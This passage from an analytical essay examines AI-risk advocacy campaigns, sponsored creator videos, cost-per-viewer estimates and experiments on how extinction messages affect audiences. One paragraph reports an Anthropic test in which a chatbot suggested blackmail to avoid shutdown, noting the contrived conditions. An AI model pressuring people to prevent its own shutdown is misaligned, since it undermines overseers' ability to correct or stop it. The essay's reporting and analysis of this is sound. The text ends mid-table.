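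A six-figure sum buys little national television advertising, but it buys more in a single city. Cable news viewers in Washington include people who write laws or vote on them. The Alliance doesn't appear to have published anything about who saw the ads or what they thought afterwards.

### "Protect What's Human"

The Future of Life Institute's campaign was larger and aimed at ordinary voters. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced on 9 February that the institute could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. That maximum is less than a sixth of what Leading the Future spent on the midterms. Cardinal & Pine, a North Carolina news site, put the state's budget for television, streaming and online advertisements at $1.2 million, which is about 11 cents per resident.

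The two 60-second films, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show farmers, carpenters, and children riding bikes and playing guitar. A narrator says that "our hands built America" and that a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work. In *'Protect what's human'*, Combs quotes other lines about whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us". The closing text is "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

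The quoted narration doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, but the institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, warned of risks to "the human race as a whole" when he spoke to Cardinal & Pine. He thought there was only a year or two to deal with them.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng complains about groups that look for whatever message will turn people against AI, and his complaint applies to this kind of gap. But the advertisements may be sincere even if they are selective. The institute could fairly reply that it had already listed economic obsolescence among its concerns, and that Megan Garcia, who endorsed the campaign, lost a son after he had long conversations with a chatbot.

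The message might still not build support for the prohibition on superintelligence that the institute had called for four months earlier. "Regulate AI" is a much weaker demand, and a parent moved by the films might support strict rules on chatbots for children but have no opinion about superintelligence.

Hardin also wrote that large majorities in the five states already strongly supported regulating AI. If so, the advertisements could change few minds, and their more realistic purpose was to make the issue matter more to people who already agreed, so that they would put pressure on politicians. Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that the public had "to demand change from the government". The institute doesn't appear to have published surveys, taken before and after the campaign, that compare the five states with similar states where the advertisements didn't run.

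### "Do Not Accept"

MIRI chose to talk about extinction directly. It wrote in its 2024 communications strategy that it had tried opinion articles, podcasts and interviews, and that it was hard to measure which worked. It hoped to expand into books, videos and possibly film. Yudkowsky and Soares's book followed in 2025. In November 2026 MIRI launched "Do Not Accept", a film and website made with the agency Don't Panic. It planned to show the film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York.

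The website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. Its headings include "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control" and "You accept that we don't understand how they work". The line "You don't have to accept this" follows each heading. The text below the headings cites the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe.

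The boldest heading is "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone". The figure given with it, 38 to 51 of every 100 AI researchers, comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. It is the share who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad, which varied with the wording of the question. A 10% chance is frightening, but far from "very likely".

rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was glad that MIRI was running the campaign but complained that the film tells viewers superintelligence threatens everything they love without giving any reason to believe it. Most people already agree that extinction would be bad, rcc argued, so making them feel sad about it changes nothing. The film needs to connect extinction to superintelligence, a link that rcc thought was far from obvious to an average person. rcc also objected that MIRI never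 defined superintelligence, and that viewers might confuse it with "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for AI in general.

Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know from films such as *The Terminator* that AI might kill everyone. He thought people often respond better when emotion comes before argument. rcc answered that most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about their mistakes, which makes *The Terminator* seem far-fetched. Another reader, Seth Herd, thought any advertising was better than none, because having none suggests that few people really care.

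The website does attempt an argument, so the criticism is stronger against the film than against the campaign as a whole. The site compares training an AI to breeding an animal, explains that companies can't build specific goals into their systems, and points out that humans took over the planet when they became its smartest species. But cinema-goers see this argument only if they are curious enough to look up the site. rcc compared this to an advertisement that claims scientists are trying to kill you and asks you to read more online. How much the criticism matters depends on how many cinema-goers visit the site. MIRI could count them, but it doesn't seem to have published that number or a budget.

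### Using someone else's audience

Videos that ControlAI sponsored on other channels got far more views than its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that all the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel had received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million views, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of *SciShow*, a science programme hosted by the author Hank Green, got 1.8 million.

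Most of that difference comes from the size of *SciShow*'s existing audience, and an episode on another subject might have done as well. ControlAI was paying to reach that audience. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Inquirer that creators are now a big part of how the public gets information. Groups that warn about AI have also approached the hosts of *Veritasium*, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who posts tips on using AI to her TikTok account, @askcatgpt.

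Some donors pay to train creators rather than for particular videos. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in the San Francisco Bay Area, took about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and a woman who had made videos about romance novels. The Future of Life Institute launched a digital media fund in 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month through it. By April 2026 the fund had supported 30 projects. The $8 million that the institute set aside for "Protect What's Human" would cover nearly seven years of the fund's planned spending.

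In July 2026 nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, moved into a converted hotel in Berkeley for a month of free accommodation, partly paid for by MIRI. The programme was called Plz Don't Kill Us. Its main rule, according to Transformer's article of the same name, was that everyone had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave. The writer Aella, one of the organisers, had watched technical people try to explain AI risk and thought they were terrible at it.

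These creators may also reach people that MIRI and ControlAI otherwise wouldn't. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow who was born in Kenya and has lived mostly in London, told The Inquirer that about 70% of her TikTok audience is female. She mostly talks about AI in relation to jobs.

### Control of the script

Sponsors vary in how much of a video's content they control. Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel, said in September 2026 that an agency had offered her a large fee to promote the idea that AI would destroy humanity. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the agency would not name its funder and had already written the script, chosen the papers she should cite and decided that she should show fear on camera. She refused the offer. Nobody has identified the client, so her account is evidence that somebody makes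 such offers, but not that any group named here does.

The Frame Fellowship controlled which subjects fellows covered more than what they said about them. During the eight weeks, 60% of each fellow's output had to be about AI's effects on society, such as extinction or automation at work. The Berkeley programme was looser and allowed videos about anything that wasn't "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel. Its organisers instead had influence through the people participants met there, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who visited. As with the Tarbell fellowships, donors exert much of their influence by choosing the people involved.

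It is less clear who had the final say over the *SciShow* episode. A critic writing on fromjason.xyz noticed in *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) that Green read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction almost word for word but left out "extinction". The word was also missing from the video's description, although it appeared three times on the ControlAI page that the description linked to. Either *SciShow* softened its sponsor's message or ControlAI accepted milder language to keep the audience comfortable. Green told The Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", which makes the first explanation a little more likely.

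A creator with complete freedom may still exaggerate, because viewers reward it. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel called *Species*, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then found a detail in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video got 10 million views. Huxiu complains that short videos about Anthropic's blackmail tests tend to leave out the conditions. The researchers had deliberately blocked the model's legitimate options, and nobody had observed such blackmail in real use. A sponsor who insisted on those caveats would get a more accurate video but reach fewer people.

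### Disclosure and covert persuasion

The essay on fromjason.xyz makes a stronger objection to sponsored video than the missing word. It argues that in the *SciShow* episode, "The video itself is the advertisement", and that viewers take it as a science lesson from a presenter they trust. By contrast, when a creator reviews a phone and then advertises a phone case, viewers can tell the review from the advertisement.

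The essay mistakenly faults Green for telling viewers that Nobel Prize winners had signed the statement. Two signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, won Nobel Prizes in 2024. The essay also quotes Carl Brown, who makes videos about software and turned down ControlAI, as saying that the group feels like "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". That is hard to reconcile with ControlAI's campaign to ban what the leading companies are trying to build. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, made a narrower version of the charge to The Inquirer. He doubts that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but thinks many are too cosy with the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

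Green's defenders can point out that the public knew of ControlAI's payment and that he has interviewed both Nate Soares and critics of AI hype without being paid. But a viewer who sees a sponsor's name may assume that the sponsor bought only an advertising break. If ControlAI paid for the episode and suggested its subject, a disclosure saying so would be more useful than "sponsored by ControlAI".

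Hossenfelder said that most such deals are never disclosed. The best evidence of undisclosed payments concerns the other side of the debate. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reported the findings of a *WIRED* investigation of Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network. Marketing agencies gave creators suggested scripts for praising American AI while cooking or looking after their children. Some posts had an advertising label but did not make clear who had paid for them. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) found more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to share articles, mostly without disclosing it. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers". Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a critic of the AI industry, and nobody seems to have searched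 as hard for undisclosed payments from the groups that warn about AI.

Those groups also look for ordinary people. People First, the public relations firm that recruited creators for "Protect What's Human", asked for construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans. Huxiu compares this with the American publicist Edward Bernays, who promoted cigarettes in the 1920s by having ordinary women smoke in public. The comparison is fair if the firm pays people to express worries they didn't already have, but unfair to a teacher who already worries about AI and accepts some money to talk about it. Viewers have no way to tell these cases apart.

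### The cost of a minute's attention

In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to calculate what donors get for their money. He worked with Austin Chen of Manifund, a funding platform that had given money to some video makers. They proposed this formula:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Dividing the result by the cost in dollars lets donors compare channels. Cost includes the value of unpaid work, minus what the channel earns from advertisements and sponsors. When creators gave no data on how much of a video people watched, Abramovitch generally assumed 33%.

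The three Qs are weights that the donor chooses:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. An average person, picked at random from the whole world, counts as 1. Someone with more influence, or at a turning point in a career, counts for more. Abramovitch expected most values to be between 1 and 10, though an audience consisting only of the US president might be worth a billion.
- Qf is fidelity, or how well the video conveys something important. The standard is an average minute by Robert Miles, one of the earliest YouTubers to explain AI safety. If a donor would swap two minutes of another video for one of Miles's, that video's Qf is 0.5.
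- Qm is how far the donor agrees with the message, from 1 for exactly what the donor wants to say to −1 for the exact opposite.

Suppose a sponsored science video with 1.8 million views, like the *SciShow* episode, lasts 10 minutes and costs $100,000, and people watch a third of it on average. The price is invented because ControlAI's fee isn't public. Viewers spend 6 million minutes watching, or 60 minutes per dollar. If the donor sets Qa at 3 for a mostly American audience, Qf at 0.5 and Qm at 1, the video yields 60 × 3 × 0.5 × 1, or 90 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

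For comparison, Abramovitch estimated that people had watched about 31.6 million minutes of Robert Miles's videos and that the videos had cost about $1 million to make over ten years. Miles's Qf is 1 by definition. If the donor agrees with him completely, Qm is also 1.

| | Sponsored science video | Robert Miles's channel |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer minutes | 6 million | 31.6 million |
| Cost | $100,000 | $1 million |
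| Minutes per dollar, no weights | 60 | 32 |
| Weighted, with Qa of 3 for both | 90 | 95 |
| Weighted, with Qa of 3 and 12 | 90 | 379 |

The sponsored video is nearly twice as good a bargain before weighting, but less than a quarter as good at the bottom of the table, after weighting. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a 12 because almost everyone he asked to name an AI safety YouTuber mentioned Miles first, and a few credited Miles with their careers. One creator in the ranking objected that Miles came to mind because he had been making such videos longest. If a donor wanted only a ban on superintelligence and thought the science video was half as good as a direct demand for one, the video's score would fall from 90 to 45, and Andrew Ng might well give it a negative score.

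The same creator thought his own YouTube channel deserved a much higher rating than Abramovitch gave it. Abramovitch's weights for the channel multiplied to 0.2, while the creator's came to 2.7, more than 13 times as much for the same videos. Both men knew the subject well, and neither could prove the other wrong. Abramovitch expected such disagreements and invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own values.

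Even the ranking's supposedly objective numbers were unreliable. The creator said that his TikTok account produced 389 minutes per dollar, not the 18 in the ranking, because Abramovitch had underestimated how long people watched and had counted $24,000 of costs instead of $8,000. If all his unpaid weeks count as a cost, the figure is about 160. He also pointed out that the ranking credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, which was the total for the institute's whole channel, including popular films about killer drones and nuclear war. The podcast itself had about 1 million.

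Some conclusions are more robust than the ranking, such as the advantage of good AI safety channels over advertising. Abramovitch put these channels at 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. A 30-second slot in the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million, the same as the institute's maximum budget for "Protect What's Human", and reached about 120 million Americans. That is roughly 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 if each American viewer is weighted as three. YouTube charges about 3 cents to show someone around 15 seconds of a promoted video, also about 8 minutes per dollar. At that rate, ControlAI could buy 1.8 million views of its own video for about $54,000. Most of those viewers would leave after a few seconds, whereas *SciShow*'s audience chose to watch. If the *SciShow* sponsorship really cost close to $100,000, ControlAI was paying mainly for viewers' time and trust, since it could have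 bought the views for less.

Donors could also misuse the result. In September 2025 Mox, an event space in San Francisco, announced a paid three-month fellowship for 20 new video makers and justified it with an estimate of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. That estimate came from existing channels, some with years of practice. Abramovitch warned that he had measured average results, while donors need to know how much an extra dollar would achieve. A beginner with no subscribers will probably do worse than average, at least at first.

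### Views, minutes, minds and emails

A campaign can reach people, hold their attention, change their beliefs and get them to act. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the next.

The budgets of the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute don't measure any of these. ControlAI's figures of 1.6 and 1.8 million do measure reach, but they count views rather than people, as do the figures for Coxon's post. Advertising can also inflate view counts. The creator who disputed Abramovitch's ranking suggested checking the number of likes. A video with 20,000 views and 50 likes has at most about a twentieth of the likes that an unpromoted video would normally get, which suggests that somebody bought most of the views.

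Abramovitch's unweighted minutes measure attention better than views do. But they treat every minute as equally valuable, so one enthusiast who watches ten hours of podcasts counts as much as 600 people who each watch one minute. The 600 are surely worth more if the aim is to bring the issue to new people, though the enthusiast may be worth more if the aim is to recruit a researcher. His weights are a donor's guess about what the attention is worth, so a high score can't show that anybody changed their mind.

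None of these campaigns has published figures on what its audience believes. Spartz's video had 10 million viewers, but that count doesn't show whether it made them more afraid of AI.

There is a little evidence about whether these videos lead viewers to act. ControlAI collaborated with a small channel, *Siliconversations*, on a video called *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*. The trick was to email a politician using ControlAI's online tool. Another video maker said the video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. He believed that ControlAI's collaboration with a much larger channel, *Rational Animations*, had produced far fewer emails despite getting about 1.4 million views. The likely reason is that *Siliconversations* spent the whole video asking people to send the email, while *Rational Animations* mainly explained the risk.

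Campaigners can't control everything people do in response to their message. In 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". One alleged attacker among the book's many readers is poor evidence of its usual effect, and nothing connects him to a sponsored video. But a group that takes credit for 2,000 emails must also count the results it doesn't want.

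ControlAI could improve the evidence cheaply by giving each sponsored creator a different link to its email tool and publishing each video's fee, views and number of emails sent. Donors could then compare the cost per email for *SciShow* and *Siliconversations* without having to agree on how much a viewer is worth.

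## Experiments on what messages do to audiences

ControlAI can count the emails people send after watching a video, but some senders may already have been worried about AI. Randomised experiments avoid this problem because the groups they compare differ at the start only by chance. Few such experiments have dealt with AI risk, and some of the best-known tests of messages about it have no comparison group.

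### Extinction and present harms in the same head

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". Kayser-Bril makes a similar complaint about extinction warnings. One version of this complaint is the psychological claim that people who hear about extinction will worry less about biased software or lost jobs.

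Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

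Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect participants' answers. Three groups each read five headlines, each with a few opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as discrimination, and the third about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Not every experiment included all three ratings.

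The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance alone, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

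| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
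| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they increased it. Some of that increase may have come from reading any alarming news about AI, since the control group read none.

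One result does fit the critics' prediction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, and after adjustment this only just missed significance. The third and largest experiment didn't reproduce it. Its published P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely. In the second experiment, half the participants were British and everyone rated only one statement about immediate harms, while participants in the third rated several. These differences could explain the discrepancy, but the simplest explanation is still that one of 69 tests produced this result by chance.

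People thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read. They rated the potential impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

### Editors and lawmakers

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her conclusion is about individuals, who can worry about two things at once more easily than a newspaper can put two stories at the top of its front page. The experiments didn't study journalists or lawmakers at work, and they didn't measure articles, budgets or bills.

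The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise counts the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but it leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

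Some lawmakers share that concern. The House of Lords concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is some evidence against that concern, because it dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs even after months of warnings about extinction. But nobody knows what the order would have contained without those warnings.

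News outlets rarely let researchers decide what they publish, which makes agenda-setting hard to study by experiment. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded 48 American outlets, most of them small, to take part in one. In each trial, a few outlets agreed to publish articles on a subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers chose a two-week period in which they expected nothing unusual, then randomly picked the week in which the articles would appear. They ran 35 of these trials and counted Twitter posts about the policy area in each.

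Twitter posts on the articles' subjects rose by about 19% on the first day. Over the whole week they rose by about 9%, and the extra posts equaled about 63% of an ordinary day's total. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view taken in the articles. A handful of small outlets could therefore change how much Twitter users talked about a subject, and even what they said. However, Twitter users aren't typical of the public, and none of the articles was about AI.

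The researchers also didn't check whether the extra discussion displaced other subjects. The same design could test this for AI. Outlets would publish articles about extinction in randomly chosen weeks, and researchers would count the posts, articles in other newspapers and parliamentary questions about deepfakes or discrimination. If coverage of extinction crowds out discussion of present harms, those counts should fall in the weeks when the articles run.

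### Jobs, children or extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend that campaign groups talk first about the dangers AI poses to jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives, but they concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect responses to AI. They have professional experience of campaigning and an interest in which messages campaigns choose. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their two co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

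They ran their own test over two days in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and recruited 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition in mind. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas a rating scale lets them rate every message as important.

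Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Mental health did poorly, but Trippenbach and colleagues still recommend it as a topic. They attribute the poor result to one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. The other two mental health messages were chosen as best about as often as worst.

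The test ranked people's preferences. Everyone saw messages on several themes and there was no control group, so it can't show that any message changed an opinion or led to a signature. People may also be wrong about what would move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes research in which people said they would respond best to a gentle, polite message about climate change. When the researchers tried different messages on 350,000 people, urgent instructions and pictures of local floods worked better. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar gap in their focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

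A randomised trial in Britain gives stronger evidence. The Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran it in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, reports that participants read about a harm from AI before the researchers measured their willingness to act. On an index with environmental harm at 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

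In both the trial and the American ranking, extinction was a poor way to get the general public to act. Their results for jobs were less consistent. An index doesn't show the size of the effects, because a message that scored 14 could have moved nearly as many people as one that scored 38, or hardly any. The petition figure covers the whole sample, so it doesn't show which harm produced the signatures.

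The forum post reports the same pattern outside the trial. PauseAI's largest protest drew about 300 people in London, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town drew more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is weak because signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a protest, and the signers were objecting to something planned near their homes.

Campaigners may not have to focus on a single danger. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that begins with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, goes on to the Hugging Face break-in, and then moves to catastrophe. The firm reports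 that this story worked with both sexes and both ideologies. However, focus groups are small, and the firm did not randomly assign participants to hear the story in different orders.

Leading with nearer harms also has the same weakness as "Protect What's Human". It may win support for retraining or age limits, which would not stop a company from building superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves warn that public pressure could fade after parental controls or a symbolic ban. They hope that anger about a particular harm will lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which would apply to catastrophic risks too.

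No experiment seems to have tested that hope, though one would not be difficult to run. Participants could read about jobs, children or extinction, then rate their support for several policies, from age limits on chatbots to MIRI's proposed cap on computing power. If the message about children raised support for age limits but not for the cap, groups that want a ban on superintelligence would gain little from using that message.

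The best message also depends on the audience, and one that does badly with the average adult can still work well with legislators. According to the forum post, a three-person team at ControlAI used warnings of extinction to get more than 100 British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures.

### Articles, videos and a lecture

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to raise public awareness of existential risks, tested existing news items. In its first round, it surveyed 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands in groups of 50. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video, then estimated again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles.

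In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for a worldwide halt, raised the average estimate by 11 points. Another *TIME* article and a Fox News article about Geoffrey Hinton raised it by about 4. A Fox News video raised estimates by about 8 points, as much as an item from *The Economist*, which participants trusted far more. This counts against the group's suggestion that trusted outlets persuade people more.

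With 50 people per item, these differences mean little. If individual changes typically vary by about 20 points around the average, each group's average has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Two equally persuasive articles could then plausibly produce rises of 4 and 11 points.

The larger weakness is the lack of a control group. A person who has just read about AI wiping out humanity, and is then asked the same question again, can guess which answer the researchers expect. Asking people directly whether their views have changed is an even weaker method. In Wilson's pilot study, 79% of participants said about three minutes of reading had made them more concerned, but he had no other evidence of the change.

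In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes informal polls of about 570 Americans, who estimated the risk of human extinction or disempowerment before and after reading an argument. One of the eleven supposed arguments for danger was only that AI might contribute a good deal to music production. Oddly, participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates.

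In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same estimate twice, 20% raised theirs and 15% lowered theirs. The average rose by only about 1.3%, far less than in the Existential Risk Observatory's tests. An appeal to expert opinion did worst. One reader plausibly suggested that this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. Participants had started with an average estimate of 24%, so the lower figure may have reassured them.

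Two studies from 2026 tested longer exposure. The first, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), compared the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after a Harvard lecture by Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Their average estimate of the risk, assuming companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

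That pattern makes sense if a talk matters most to people who are new to its arguments, but the audience was far from typical. They had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the comparison leaves out about half of the 180 attendees. Soares was the speaker and a co-author of both the book and the study. Kestin put counterarguments to him on stage, so the study tested the effect of a discussion rather than a one-sided speech.

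In the second study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans extracts from three articles about catastrophic and other severe harms from AI. Afterwards the readers took a much more negative view of AI's effect on society. Their answers were about 147,000 times more probable if their views had changed than if they had not, a ratio called a Bayes factor. This is overwhelming evidence that views changed, but it doesn't show how much they changed.

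Readers also lost confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, which is surprising because the articles were about that subject. On both topics, Hou and colleagues used different questions before and after the reading, always in the same order, so any change in the answers could partly reflect the different questions.

In the main part of their study, a randomised comparison, another 718 people read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half of the articles described AI in human terms, for example by saying that nobody understands how models "think", while the others referred to the mechanisms behind the models. The wording made little or no difference to most of the readers' views. The kind of language Moody objected to, such as "rogue", may therefore have little effect in a single article, although years of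 exposure might have more.

### From the laboratory to the living room

Participants in nearly all these studies had to read or watch the message, which researchers call forced exposure, and most were paid to do so. Outside a study, people scroll past headlines or leave the room during commercials. If a video changes the minds of 2% of the people who watch it attentively, and a quarter of those it reaches do so, it changes the minds of 0.5% of its audience. People who keep reading or watching are also more likely to have been interested already.

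Political advertisements have small effects even on people who have to watch them. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with about 34,000 Americans, using 49 advertisements, mostly from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

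*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger trial, which took place where people normally see advertisements. A group opposed to Donald Trump spent $8.9 million on eight months of social media advertising in 2020, slightly more than the maximum budget for "Protect What's Human". On average, the advertising had no detectable effect on whether people voted.

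Messages may change opinions about AI more easily than opinions about presidential candidates. By 2016 most Americans had firm opinions of Trump and Hillary Clinton, whereas many people have hardly thought about superintelligence. The Harvard results fit that idea, since newcomers to the subject changed their views most. But later messages may undo those new opinions just as easily.

Opinions also drift back without any opposing message. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues randomised when and where about $2 million of advertising for the governor of Texas would run (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). The ads clearly raised his support, but the effect mostly disappeared within about a week. None of the studies of AI messages described here reports a later follow-up. The Existential Risk Observatory didn't measure how long its effects lasted,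 though it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

That figure allows a rough calculation. Suppose an advertisement reaches 2 million people, a little more than the 1.8 million views that The Philadelphia Inquirer reported for ControlAI's *SciShow* episode, and changes the minds of 1%, or 20,000 people. If half of them return to their old opinion, 10,000 remain changed. If they were spread evenly across the United States, there would be about 23 in each congressional district.

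The 1% has to be a net figure. An advertisement that wins over 3% of its viewers and puts off 2% has the same net effect as one that wins over 1% and puts off nobody. At the hypothetical price of $100,000 used earlier for a sponsored science video, each lasting change of mind would cost $10. If the true effect were 0.1%, each would cost $100.

Opposing messages could reduce the number further. In its first poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments beneath each argument that AI is dangerous. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average.

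Reassuring messages can also influence views on policy. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Positive messages about AI's effect on the environment made people more optimistic about that effect and reduced their support for regulation. Experiments that test one message at a time can't show the combined effect of competing messages, such as a ControlAI warning and a cheerful chatbot commercial seen on the same evening.

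### How many people an experiment needs

Small effects matter to campaigns that reach millions, but they are expensive to detect. Suppose 50% of the public supports a ban on superintelligence, and a film raises this to 51%. To detect the change, researchers compare a group that sees the film with a group that doesn't. They normally accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the one-point effect if it is real, which is called 80% power.

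The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is support without the film and p₂ is support with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.51, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4999 ÷ 0.0001, or about 39,200 people in each group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between p₁ and p₂, detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many people.

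| People in each of two groups | Smallest change from 50% that the experiment would reliably detect |
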